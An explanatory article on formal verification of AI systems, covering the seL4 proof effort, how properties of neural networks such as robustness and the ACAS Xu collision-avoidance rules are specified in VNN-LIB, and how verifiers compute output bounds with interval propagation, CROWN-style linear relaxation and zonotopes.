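# Automated Formal Verification of AI Systems

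## What formal verification is and where experts are needed

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement on every input the requirement covers. Engineers use it where a fault would be expensive or dangerous, as in compilers, cryptographic libraries and the cores of operating systems. The usual names for the requirement are *property* and *specification*. The computer scientist Jeannette Wing, in *Trustworthy AI* (2020), writes the task in one line:

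$$E, M \models P$$

Here M is a mathematical model of the system, P is the property, and E is the set of assumptions about the system's environment. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". For an AI system, M may model a single neural network or a larger machine that contains one, such as a self-driving car.

For most of its history, formal verification has depended on a small number of specialists who build each proof by hand. Applying it to AI systems raises the question of how much of this work machines can do.

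### Proof compared with testing

A test runs the system on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Tan (2026) points out in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that testing and code review cover only a sample of what a system can do. For example, a function might compute the absolute value of a 32-bit integer by flipping the sign of negative numbers. This works for all but one of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs. It fails on −2,147,483,648 because the largest positive number in the format is 2,147,483,647, and on common hardware flipping the sign gives back the same negative number. A million random tests have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting this input. Anyone who tries to prove that the output is never negative will find the error, because the proof needs the step "if x is negative, then −x is positive", which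 is false for this input.

A computer could test every value of a single 32-bit input, and doing so would be a proof. Two such inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible values. When there are this many possible inputs, only an argument that treats many of them at once can cover them all.

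### Proof assistants and solvers

Two traditions of tools have developed for producing such arguments. In a *proof assistant*, a person writes the proof in a formal language and the program checks each step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces these tools from Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath of 1967 through Robin Milner's LCF to Coq (now Rocq) and Isabelle in the 1980s; Lean followed in 2013. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, describes their shared architecture, in which a small logical *kernel* checks every step and large libraries of earlier results surround it. A fault elsewhere in the assistant may waste the user's time, but a correct kernel will still reject a false theorem. Proof assistants can express nearly any mathematics, but the user has to supply the ideas and most of the detail.

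*Solvers* search for an answer automatically, within a restricted logic. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or shows that none exist. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also contain elements such as arithmetic. To prove a property, one has the solver search for a violation. For example, to prove that 2x + 1 is at most 3 whenever x lies between 0 and 1, the solver searches for an x in that range with 2x + 1 > 3. If it shows that none exists, the claim holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. If it finds one, that x is a *counterexample*. Model checkers, a related family of tools, explore the states that a model of a system can reach and look for one that breaks the property.

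*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 account from Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, describes the choice between the traditions as a trade-off between generality and automation. Restricting the mathematics makes reasoning easier to automate. Amazon's cloud service, for example, runs SMT solvers a billion times a day to check access rules, without anyone writing a proof. General mathematics needs a proof assistant and a patient expert. Languages such as Dafny, F* and Verus are in between. The programmer annotates the code with specifications and intermediate claims, and an SMT solver attempts the rest of the proof.

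An automatic verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question of its kind. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always answers "unknown" is sound. No tool can be both sound and complete for ordinary programs, however much computing power it has, because software verification is undecidable in general, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes. A tool can be both for some narrower classes of systems and properties, and the class that matters most here is a simple kind of neural network.

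### What a proof by hand costs

The best-documented proof by hand of a large program is for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small part of an operating system that runs with full privileges on the hardware. A microkernel is unrelated to the logical kernel of a proof assistant. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof in Isabelle that the microkernel's C code always behaves as its specification describes. The code has 8,700 lines. According to the project page of the Trustworthy Systems group, the proof covers 7,500 of them and leaves out the code that starts the machine. The proof and its libraries total 200,000 lines.

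The team worked with three descriptions of the same system. An abstract specification sets out what each system call does. An executable specification, translated by a tool from a Haskell prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The last description is the C code. The team proved *refinement* between each neighbouring pair, meaning that the more abstract description allows every behaviour of the more detailed one. Many facts proved about the short abstract specification then hold for the C code without further work.

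The first refinement took most of the effort, and 80% of that went into *invariants*, conditions that hold at the start and that every step preserves. For example, the kernel keeps waiting threads in lists, and if one entry points forward to another, the second must point back to the first. This takes only a line to state, but proving it means showing that no operation anywhere in the kernel corrupts a link, including operations that have nothing to do with the lists. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another. When they later added a new kind of access right, a change to less than 5% of the code, several old invariants failed and the repair took about a person-year.

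The proof exposed 144 defects in the C code that other methods had missed. Many were typing errors or misread specifications, and some were serious enough to crash the kernel. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already exposed 16 other defects before verification began in earnest.

The work of verification has kept growing with the system. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the proof base at well over a million lines, and the seL4 Foundation has since announced a further proof, of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors. Heiser also states that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification would quadruple the work. The evidence for this is two correlations that Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*: effort rises in proportion to the length of a proof, and the length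 of a proof rises with the square of the size of the statement. The second relation held in all six projects they examined, but with widely different coefficients, and a broader study of about 200 proof collections found it in only about 50. It is therefore more useful as a warning that large specifications may take disproportionate effort than as a formula for estimating that effort.

### The expert's four jobs

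The expert's work, as seen in seL4, can be divided into four jobs. *Modelling the system* means describing it mathematically, which for seL4 included defining exactly what C programs mean. *Stating the property* means writing down what the system must do. *Finding invariants and lemmas* means finding the intermediate facts needed to prove the main claim. *Completing the proof steps* means carrying out the remaining deductions until the checker accepts them.

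Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, published a breakdown of effort that fits this division fairly well:

| Part of the seL4 work | Effort | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years | Modelling the system; completing the proof steps |
| Executable specification | 3 person-months | Modelling the system |
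| Abstract specification | 4 person-months | Stating the property |
| First refinement proof | 8 person-years | Finding invariants and lemmas; completing the proof steps |
| Second refinement proof | 3 person-years | Completing the proof steps |

The correctness proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. The team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only 6 person-years, because the tools now existed. The figures do not separate the time spent finding invariants from the time spent proving them. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a failed proof often shows that the invariant was wrong. The Galois account describes the same back-and-forth in Lean, where an attempt to prove one property showed that it was false. This led to reconsidering the choice of a data type and then to rewriting the whole development.

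One part of the verification had already been automated. The 2009 proof had to assume that the compiler translated the C code correctly. The team later removed that assumption with a toolchain that compares the compiled program with the C code and passes the resulting questions to SMT solvers. Building and applying it took about two person-years. Solvers could answer these questions because the questions fit their restricted logic. The deeper invariants did not, and in 2017 Klein and colleagues observed that even fully automatic provers need people to supply invariants or reword theorems. Language models have since begun to write such proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves up to 77.6% of a benchmark of seL4 theorems when people have already written the statements.

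Stating the property took less effort than most jobs on the list, but no tool can check the result against what people want. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof "does not guarantee that the specification describes the behaviour the user expects". Heiser explains that expectations are informal, so no proof can show that the specification matches them. The team could partly address this by proving that the specification has desirable features, such as keeping one program's data from another.

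### A neural network as an object of proof

The simplest networks in common use are *feed-forward ReLU networks*. Such a network takes a list of numbers x and passes it through ℓ layers:

$$h^{(0)} = x, \qquad h^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}\big) \quad (k = 1, \dots, \ell - 1), \qquad f(x) = W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}$$

Each W is a table of numbers called weights, each b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z) replaces every negative entry with zero. Each entry of h is the output of one *neuron*. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases by small amounts to reduce the error on examples.

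Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, sets two tiny networks of the same shape side by side. The weights of one give

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

A person can prove that this is the larger of the two inputs. The last two terms always add up to x₂, and adding ReLU(x₁ − x₂) raises the total to x₁ exactly when x₁ is the larger. The proof is short because every neuron has a role that one can name. The other network computes

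$$g(x_1, x_2) = 0.24\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.33x_1 + 0.2x_2) + 0.84\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.1x_1 + 1.13x_2) + 0.97\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2) + 0.07$$

Bollig says it is less clear what this one does. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so a tester might conclude that it also approximates the maximum.

A solver can check that guess without information about what the neurons are for. The property to check is that g stays within 0.1 of the maximum whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10. Each of the three neurons is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its value through unchanged. For any fixed choice of which neurons are on, g is a linear function, and linear arithmetic gives its largest error. The error stays within 0.07 unless x₁ is more than 11.3 times x₂. The network returns 10.853 at (10, 0), which is a counterexample to the property.

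The same reasoning works in principle for a ReLU network of any size. If the property also uses only linear arithmetic, the question is decidable, so a verifier can be both sound and complete. But verification can take too long, because each additional neuron can double the number of cases. Treating the network as a C program and using a general software verifier does not help much. The 2025 study of floating-point networks found that such tools struggle with the larger benchmark problems, so networks need their own verifiers.

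### Why the seL4 method does not carry over

The seL4 team could find invariants because people had designed the kernel and knew what each part was for. They could also change it, and the first refinement proof led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them only to ease verification. A trained network offers neither advantage. Its weights come from an optimisation procedure that does not require any neuron to have a separate purpose, so there are no named parts to build lemmas from and no designer who can explain what each part does.

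The lack of a design, rather than the network form itself, blocks the human proof. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) studied 15 small networks whose weights a language model had written from plain-language specifications, without training. They certified 12 of them for every input in a stated domain, one only after correcting a constant, and each certificate took at most about a minute to compute. One network finds shortest paths in a graph. Because its layers repeat the update of a textbook algorithm, the textbook's proof by induction applies, and it shows that the network is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and wrong beyond it. But ordinary programs exist for these tasks, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a program is simpler for a stand-alone rule. People train networks mostly for tasks that nobody knows how to program.

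Those tasks usually lack a written requirement as well. Bollig gives the example of an animal picture classifier, which is correct if it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats. Proving this would require a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who had that definition would hardly need the network. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls the specification of such perception components "extremely difficult, if not impossible". *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists formal specification among five main challenges for the field, along with modelling the environment and the system. Narrower properties can be stated exactly, for instance that a small change to a picture must not change its label.

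Specification is therefore a larger part of the difficulty for neural networks than it was for seL4, where the specification took four person-months and the proofs took eleven person-years. For a network, a solver can sometimes complete a proof that would be impossible by hand, but only after someone has written down the property to be proved. The properties people most want from AI systems, such as recognising what is really on the road or acting as their users intend, may have no formal statement, and faster solvers would not provide one.

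## Stating what the network must satisfy

Nearly every property that a network verifier accepts has the same form. The user chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the property is that every input in X gives an output in Y:

$$\forall x \in X:\; f(x) \in Y$$

Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, calls the sets X and Y pre- and post-conditions, programming terms for what must hold before and after code runs. As solvers usually do, the verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in X whose output lies outside Y.

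The user therefore writes a file that describes a failure. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out this convention in the rules of the field's annual contest. A tool proves a property by showing that the specification is *unsatisfiable*, meaning that no input meets all its conditions. Negating a requirement takes some care because it turns an *and* into an *or*. For example, "every other class scores lower" becomes "at least one other class scores as high".

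### Local robustness

An image classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. It is *locally robust* at an image x₀ with label c if no small change to the image alters the prediction:

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f_c(x) > f_j(x) \quad \text{for every other class } j$$

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single pixel value, so X is a box in which every value can move by up to ε independently of the others. One contest benchmark uses small colour photographs with 3,072 values each and sets ε to 1/255, a single step of brightness. Each value can rise, fall or stay the same, so one box can contain up to 3³⁰⁷² different pictures.

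Manino counts 13 of the contest's 25 benchmarks that test this kind of robustness and only two that test monotonicity. Robustness is convenient because a script can generate the property from a test image, its label and a value of ε. For the photograph benchmark, the proposers discarded images for which a quick attack found a counterexample or a simple method found a proof, then randomly selected 100 of the rest for each network.

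### Rules for an aircraft collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than 3 MB, to imitate the table. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder, its relative heading ψ, and the two speeds. The previous advisory and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. The network outputs scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

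Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks, which the contest still uses. The first concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft itself. The documentation of CAISAR, a platform for checking the safety and robustness of AI systems, gives it as follows, with distance in feet and speed in feet per second:

$$\rho \ge 55947.691,\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 1145,\; v_{\text{int}} \le 60 \;\Rightarrow\; f_{\text{clear}}(x) \le 1500$$

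Other properties specify which advisories the network may give. The fifth requires "strong right" when an intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left. The eighth allows only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Katz and colleagues found an input for which the network violated this property and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

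Rules like these constrain one advisory at a time. Whether following the advisories keeps two aircraft apart is a question about the whole system, because it depends on how both aircraft move.

### Monotonicity, if-then rules and error bounds

Collins Aerospace built a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. It takes a series of sensor readings, and according to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study by the European aviation safety regulator and Collins, ground maintenance uses the result. If a reading rises as a bearing wears, a higher reading should never lengthen the estimate. This is *monotonicity*:

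$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \ge f(x')$$

The formula compares two runs of the network, whereas the general form has only one. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2024) replaces such global requirements with local ones at points from the test data. At a recorded point x̄, the estimate f(x̄) is a known constant, so the verifier only has to show that f(x) ≤ f(x̄) for every x that shifts the readings upward by a limited amount, between 5% and 20% in the contest version. The paper leaves for future work how closely a set of local properties approximates the global one.

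The contest version also includes a robustness property, which limits the change in the estimate when 2 to 16 of the readings move by 5% to 40%. The *if-then* rules are independent of any test point. They require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges:

$$a \le x \le b \;\Rightarrow\; l \le f(x) \le u$$

The specification for a learned database index applies the same formula many times. An ordinary index looks up where a record is stored, while a *learned index* uses a network to predict the position, and the database then searches nearby. If the prediction is never off by more than a known distance, the search cannot miss the record. The specification is a list of paired intervals, and every key in an input interval must give a position in the matching output interval. The original design used a first network's prediction to choose among several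 others, which verifiers could not easily handle. The benchmark uses one larger network instead, so a proof about that network does not cover the original design.

### The VNN-LIB format

Verifiers read these properties in a shared text format called VNN-LIB. The network is in a separate file in ONNX, a common format for trained models. In VNN-LIB 1.0, names beginning with X stand for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. Each line asserts a comparison between them, and the user can combine comparisons with *and* and *or*. The only arithmetic is addition, subtraction and multiplication.

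When users cannot state a property directly, they build part of it into the network. One benchmark checks whether an aircraft-taxiing controller stays close to a linear approximation of itself. Because the acceptable output depends on the input, the proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a layer that computes the linear formula. Another benchmark checks a network that predicts settings for an electric power grid. The grid's physical limits involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so extra layers compute how far each prediction violates the limits.

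The same method works for tools that accept only robustness questions. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* restates six of the ten aircraft properties this way; the other four are already robustness questions. Proving that "clear of conflict" is never the winning advisory requires the best score among the other four advisories. The added layers find it by comparing two scores at a time, using ReLU as Bollig's hand-checkable maximum network does.

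The added layers become part of the specification, so a mistake in them changes the property. MathWorks also multiplies every score by −1 so that the highest one is selected. The first property then requires a score of at least −1500, and anyone who copied the original "at most 1500" would be proving a different property.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults of the first version. It had no formal grammar, so tools adopted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network with one input and one output, so people who needed two networks had to merge them into a file that nobody would deploy. It also had no way to state whether the numbers were exact reals or the rounded ones that computers use.

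Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the replacement on 14 December 2025. A property can now refer to several networks, to several inputs and outputs of each, and to values in hidden layers. It has to state its number type, and the type "real" gives a verifier explicit permission to ignore rounding. The standard also defines the exact mathematical question that each file poses, and its developers wrote that definition out in the proof assistant Agda. Global monotonicity no longer needs a fixed test point. For a bearing network with a single reading, the core of the file would be:

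```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input a float32 [1])
  (declare-output life_a float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input b float32 [1])
  (declare-output life_b float32 [1]))
(assert (<= a[0] b[0]))
(assert (< life_a[0] life_b[0]))
```

The last two lines describe the failure, in which the higher reading b gives the longer life. The "equal-to" line declares that f and g are the same network, so the verifier can reuse limits computed for one copy on the other. The arithmetic has not changed, so the power-grid benchmark would still need its extra layers. Tools can adopt the new features gradually. Each conforming verifier has a command that lists the features it supports, and the VNN-LIB Solver Database collects these lists.

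### Properties that are too weak, too strong or empty

A verifier can answer correctly and still mislead the user, because the property differs from what the user had in mind.

A property may be too weak because it covers only certain inputs. Proving that a network is robust at 100 test images does not prove that it is robust at the next one. When Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five points, they found that a change of 0.05 in the inputs could alter the advisory at one point, while no change up to 0.1 could alter it at another. If the 100 images are a random sample and all of them pass, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of images from the same source would fail. Proving robustness for all inputs at once requires two copies of the network, and Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks.

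Another weakness of robustness is that a classifier that labels every picture "dog" is robust at every picture of a dog. An easy way to catch such weaknesses is to check the property on a deliberately useless network. If that network passes, the property needs to be paired with another check, such as an accuracy measurement or an if-then rule.

A property may also be too strong, so the verifier reports violations that an expert would accept. The second ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder. It failed on 35 networks. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, and Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable. The third property forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. It held on all 42 networks tested in the original study, but MathWorks, following the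 contest, applies it to all 45, and it fails on the other three. Those three are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and τ has one of its three largest values. With that much time before the aircraft reach the same height, "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice.

*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens with images. It counts a violation as false if a domain expert would accept the network's new label for the altered picture. A handwritten 0, for example, may look like a 6 after a small change. On one network for handwritten digits, with ε = 0.03, the verifier α,β-CROWN found 695 violations. As a stand-in for the expert, Afzal and colleagues used nine other classifiers and accepted any label that at least three of them chose, which marked 48 violations as false. When they inspected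 the pictures themselves, they overturned 13 of those 48 and found 44 more, for a total of 79 false violations, or 11%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its counts.) On a network for colour photographs, the same inspection found 35 false violations out of 615, about 6%.

They then corrected the property to let the network choose any label that the nine classifiers accept for the original image. False violations on the digits fell to 22 out of 682, and the number of images with a proof rose from 294 to 307. The classifiers had caught fewer than half of the false violations that people found, so a person should still look at a sample of counterexamples before anyone retrains the network.

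Finally, a property may be empty. If a typing error requires ρ to be both above 55,000 and below 50,000, then X contains no inputs, no counterexample exists, and the verifier reports a proof. Theorems that language models write for proof assistants can be empty in the same way. One can check for this by deleting the conditions on the output and running the verifier again. If it still reports that no input exists, X is empty. This check misses a region whose inputs never occur in practice. Counting the recorded inputs that fall inside X gives some protection against that.

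### What a script can write and what it cannot

The kinds of property differ in how much of the statement comes from data:

| Property | What a script can take from data | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Images and labels | ε, and whether every picture in the box should keep its label |
| ACAS Xu rules | Reference advice from the old lookup table | The types of encounter and the advisories allowed in each |
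| Bearing life: robustness and monotonicity | Test points | Which readings indicate wear, and the sizes of the changes |
| Bearing life: if-then rules | Little | The ranges of readings and of expected life |
| Learned index | Every key and its position | The largest acceptable error |

Automation goes furthest where the network imitates something that already has an exact definition. The learned index has the database as its reference, and the power-grid network has the equations of the grid. Most of what people want from a language model has no such reference. The people who wrote the other properties knew the application or consulted someone who did. Julian and Kochenderfer, two of the five people who wrote *Reluplex*, had helped develop the ACAS Xu networks. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, thank two colleagues for advice on the bearing estimator's properties.

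Someone still has to choose the numbers a script uses. Katz and colleagues expect that acceptable robustness thresholds will have to be set separately for each input point. Benchmarks are a poor guide to suitable values, because their proposers often choose values that make the problem hard for verifiers. In the power-grid benchmark, the proposers adjusted both the size of the input changes and the permitted violation according to whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample. A grid operator would have to base those numbers on what the equipment can tolerate.

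## Computing guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs

Given a property, a verifier has to rule out violations everywhere in the input set X. It could do this by finding the network's largest output on X, but Katz and colleagues proved that such problems are NP-complete for ReLU networks, and every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Most verifiers therefore start by computing a *bound* that the output cannot exceed for any input in X, which takes less computation. If a property requires y ≤ 2.5 and the bound is 2.3, the property holds. If the bound is 2.7, the property may or may not hold, because the true maximum may be lower than the bound. Bounding methods are therefore sound, meaning they never certify a false property, but incomplete on their own, meaning they can fail to prove a true one.

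A network with two neurons is enough to compare the methods:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad -1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1$$

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) explains its verifier, DeepPoly, with a longer example that begins with the same two neurons. For a network this small, we can find the true maximum by hand. If both neurons are on, y equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, y equals x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. If both are off, y is 0. The maximum is therefore 2, so the property holds with a margin of 0.5.

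### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method carries a separate interval for each neuron through the network. This is *interval bound propagation*, or IBP. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b changes them as follows:

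$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

Here |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius calculation uses |W| because, in the worst case, every input's deviation pushes the output in the same direction. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the method applies it to both ends of each interval. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

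In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ then have centre 0 and radius 2, so each lies in [−2, 2]. ReLU turns this range into [0, 2], and adding the two neurons' outputs gives y ≤ 4, which does not prove the property.

No input produces a value near 4. The first neuron outputs 2 only when x₂ = 1, and the second only when x₂ = −1. The intervals give each neuron's range but don't capture that both neurons depend on the same x₂.

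### Linear relaxation

A verifier can keep that information by bounding each neuron with linear functions of its inputs instead of constants. DeepPoly works this way, and so does CROWN, the method introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). Sums and multiplications by fixed weights are already linear, so only the ReLUs need attention. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and its output is z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and its output is 0. A neuron with l < 0 < u is *unstable*, and the verifier encloses it between two lines:

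$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line, and no other straight line gives a tighter upper limit over the whole interval.

Any slope λ from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. DeepPoly considers only 0 and 1 and picks the one that encloses the smaller area, which is 0 if u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise. Using both lines would be more precise, but a later neuron that adds up p unstable neurons would then have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds, so Singh and colleagues keep only one line per neuron. CROWN also chooses its lines separately for each neuron, which gives it tighter bounds than Fast-Lin, an earlier method that it includes as a special case.

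The verifier then works backwards from the output, using a procedure called *back-substitution*. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer and replaces each neuron with one of its lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until the expression contains only the network's inputs, whose ranges the property specifies.

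In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is 0.5z + 1. Both weights are positive, which gives

$$y \;\le\; \big(0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 1\big) + \big(0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 1\big) \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3$$

The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. This is still above 2.5, so neither method proves the property, even though it is true. The remaining error comes from the upper lines. For example, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each neuron outputs 1, but its upper line gives 1.5. Better lower lines would not help because the calculation does not use them. Even a linear program that used every available line at once would return 3. The verifier can remove this error by splitting the problem into cases according to whether a neuron is on or off.

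Back-substitution also works better when the verifier applies it directly to the property. The longer example of Singh and colleagues ends with two class scores, one between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they do not show that the first class always scores higher. When the verifier instead back-substitutes the first score minus the second, a neuron that contributes equally to both cancels out. This difference is at least 1, so the first class always scores higher.

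### Tuning the lower lines

The lower lines matter as soon as a weight is negative. Suppose the plus sign between the two neurons becomes a minus sign:

$$d = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

An upper bound on d needs the lower line of the second neuron. If α stands for its slope, then

$$d \;\le\; 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 1 - \alpha(x_1 - x_2)$$

With α = 1, the maximum of the right-hand side is 3. With any α up to 0.5, it drops to 2, which is the true maximum of d. The slopes 0 and 1 enclose the same area here, so the area rule does not determine which to use.

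α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) present in *Fast and Complete*, treats the slope at each unstable neuron as an adjustable number. It improves the slopes with the same gradient calculations that train networks. In the example, the bound equals 1 + 2α when α is above 0.5, so reducing α by 0.1 lowers the bound by 0.2, and the steps continue until α reaches 0.5. When the goal is to raise a lower bound, the procedure is called gradient ascent. The search does not have to find the best slopes. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early costs precision but never soundness.

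Earlier verifiers obtained their tighter bounds by solving linear programs. If the ranges [l, u] of the hidden neurons are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. Xu and colleagues point out that α-CROWN can give a tighter bound because the ranges in later layers depend on the slopes in earlier ones. Better slopes narrow these ranges, which lowers the upper lines in the later layers. A linear program cannot adjust the ranges, since making them variables would make the problem non-linear.

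α-CROWN also runs on GPUs, where it computes a bound one to two orders of magnitude faster than a linear program. Xu and colleagues built it into a verifier that splits problems into cases. On the deepest of their three test networks, the average time per problem was 82 seconds, compared with 2,855 for an older verifier that used the same rule for choosing splits. The older verifier hit the one-hour limit on 54% of the problems, so the average understates the difference.

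### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers describe the set of values a layer can produce as a geometric shape. A *zonotope* is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own term between −1 and 1:

$$\{\,c + e_1 g_1 + \dots + e_m g_m : -1 \le e_i \le 1\,\}$$

Neurons that share a term stay linked, so cancellation works as it does in back-substitution. At an unstable ReLU, the upper and lower lines must be parallel, and a new term covers the gap between them. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, used zonotopes in DeepZ, the predecessor of DeepPoly. In the worked example, each neuron becomes 0.5z + 0.5 + 0.5e, and the output is

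$$y = x_1 + 1 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2$$

This ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound is the same as before, but the lower bound is worse. A lower line with slope 0 would have proved that y is never negative.

A *star set* has the same form as a zonotope, except that linear constraints on the terms replace the fixed limits of −1 and 1. It can therefore keep both lower lines and the upper one, but computing a bound from it generally requires solving a linear program. A star set can also be exact if the verifier splits it in two whenever a neuron could be either on or off, although each split can double the number of sets. Among the tools in Kaulen and colleagues' 2025 contest report, CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, nnenum and NNV use star sets, and α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds with tuned slopes.

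### Why bounds loosen with depth

Intervals lose more precision with every layer. Consider a layer without ReLUs that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Applying it twice gives (2x₁, 2x₂), so the true range doubles every two layers. Interval propagation doubles the radius at every layer because it does not account for the cancellation. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the true range after ten layers is −32 to 32, but the intervals give −1,024 to 1,024. This growing overestimate is called the *wrapping effect*. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) state in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that interval widths grow in proportion to ρᵏ over k layers. Here |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value, and ρ is its spectral radius, the factor by which each multiplication by |W| eventually stretches a vector.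 In this example, ρ is 2.

Back-substitution gives the exact range here, since there is nothing to relax. In a real network, each unstable ReLU adds some error. The gap between the ReLU and its upper line is widest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). For the range [−2, 2] this is 1, and for [−4, 4] it is 2. A loose range in one layer therefore produces higher upper lines, which give looser ranges in the next layer. Loose ranges can also make a neuron look unstable when it is always on or always off, so the verifier relaxes it unnecessarily.

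### What bounding costs in time and memory

Before a verifier can draw the lines for a layer, it needs a range [l, u] for every neuron in it. Precise ranges require back-substitution for each of those neurons as well as for the output. According to Singh and colleagues, back-substitution for one neuron takes n²L operations, up to a constant factor, in a network with L layers of at most n neurons. This comes to n³L² for the whole network, so doubling both the width and the depth multiplies the work by 32.

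Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so a GPU can bound many of them at once. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* presents GPUPoly, which is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks. It is little or no faster on networks trained to resist attacks.
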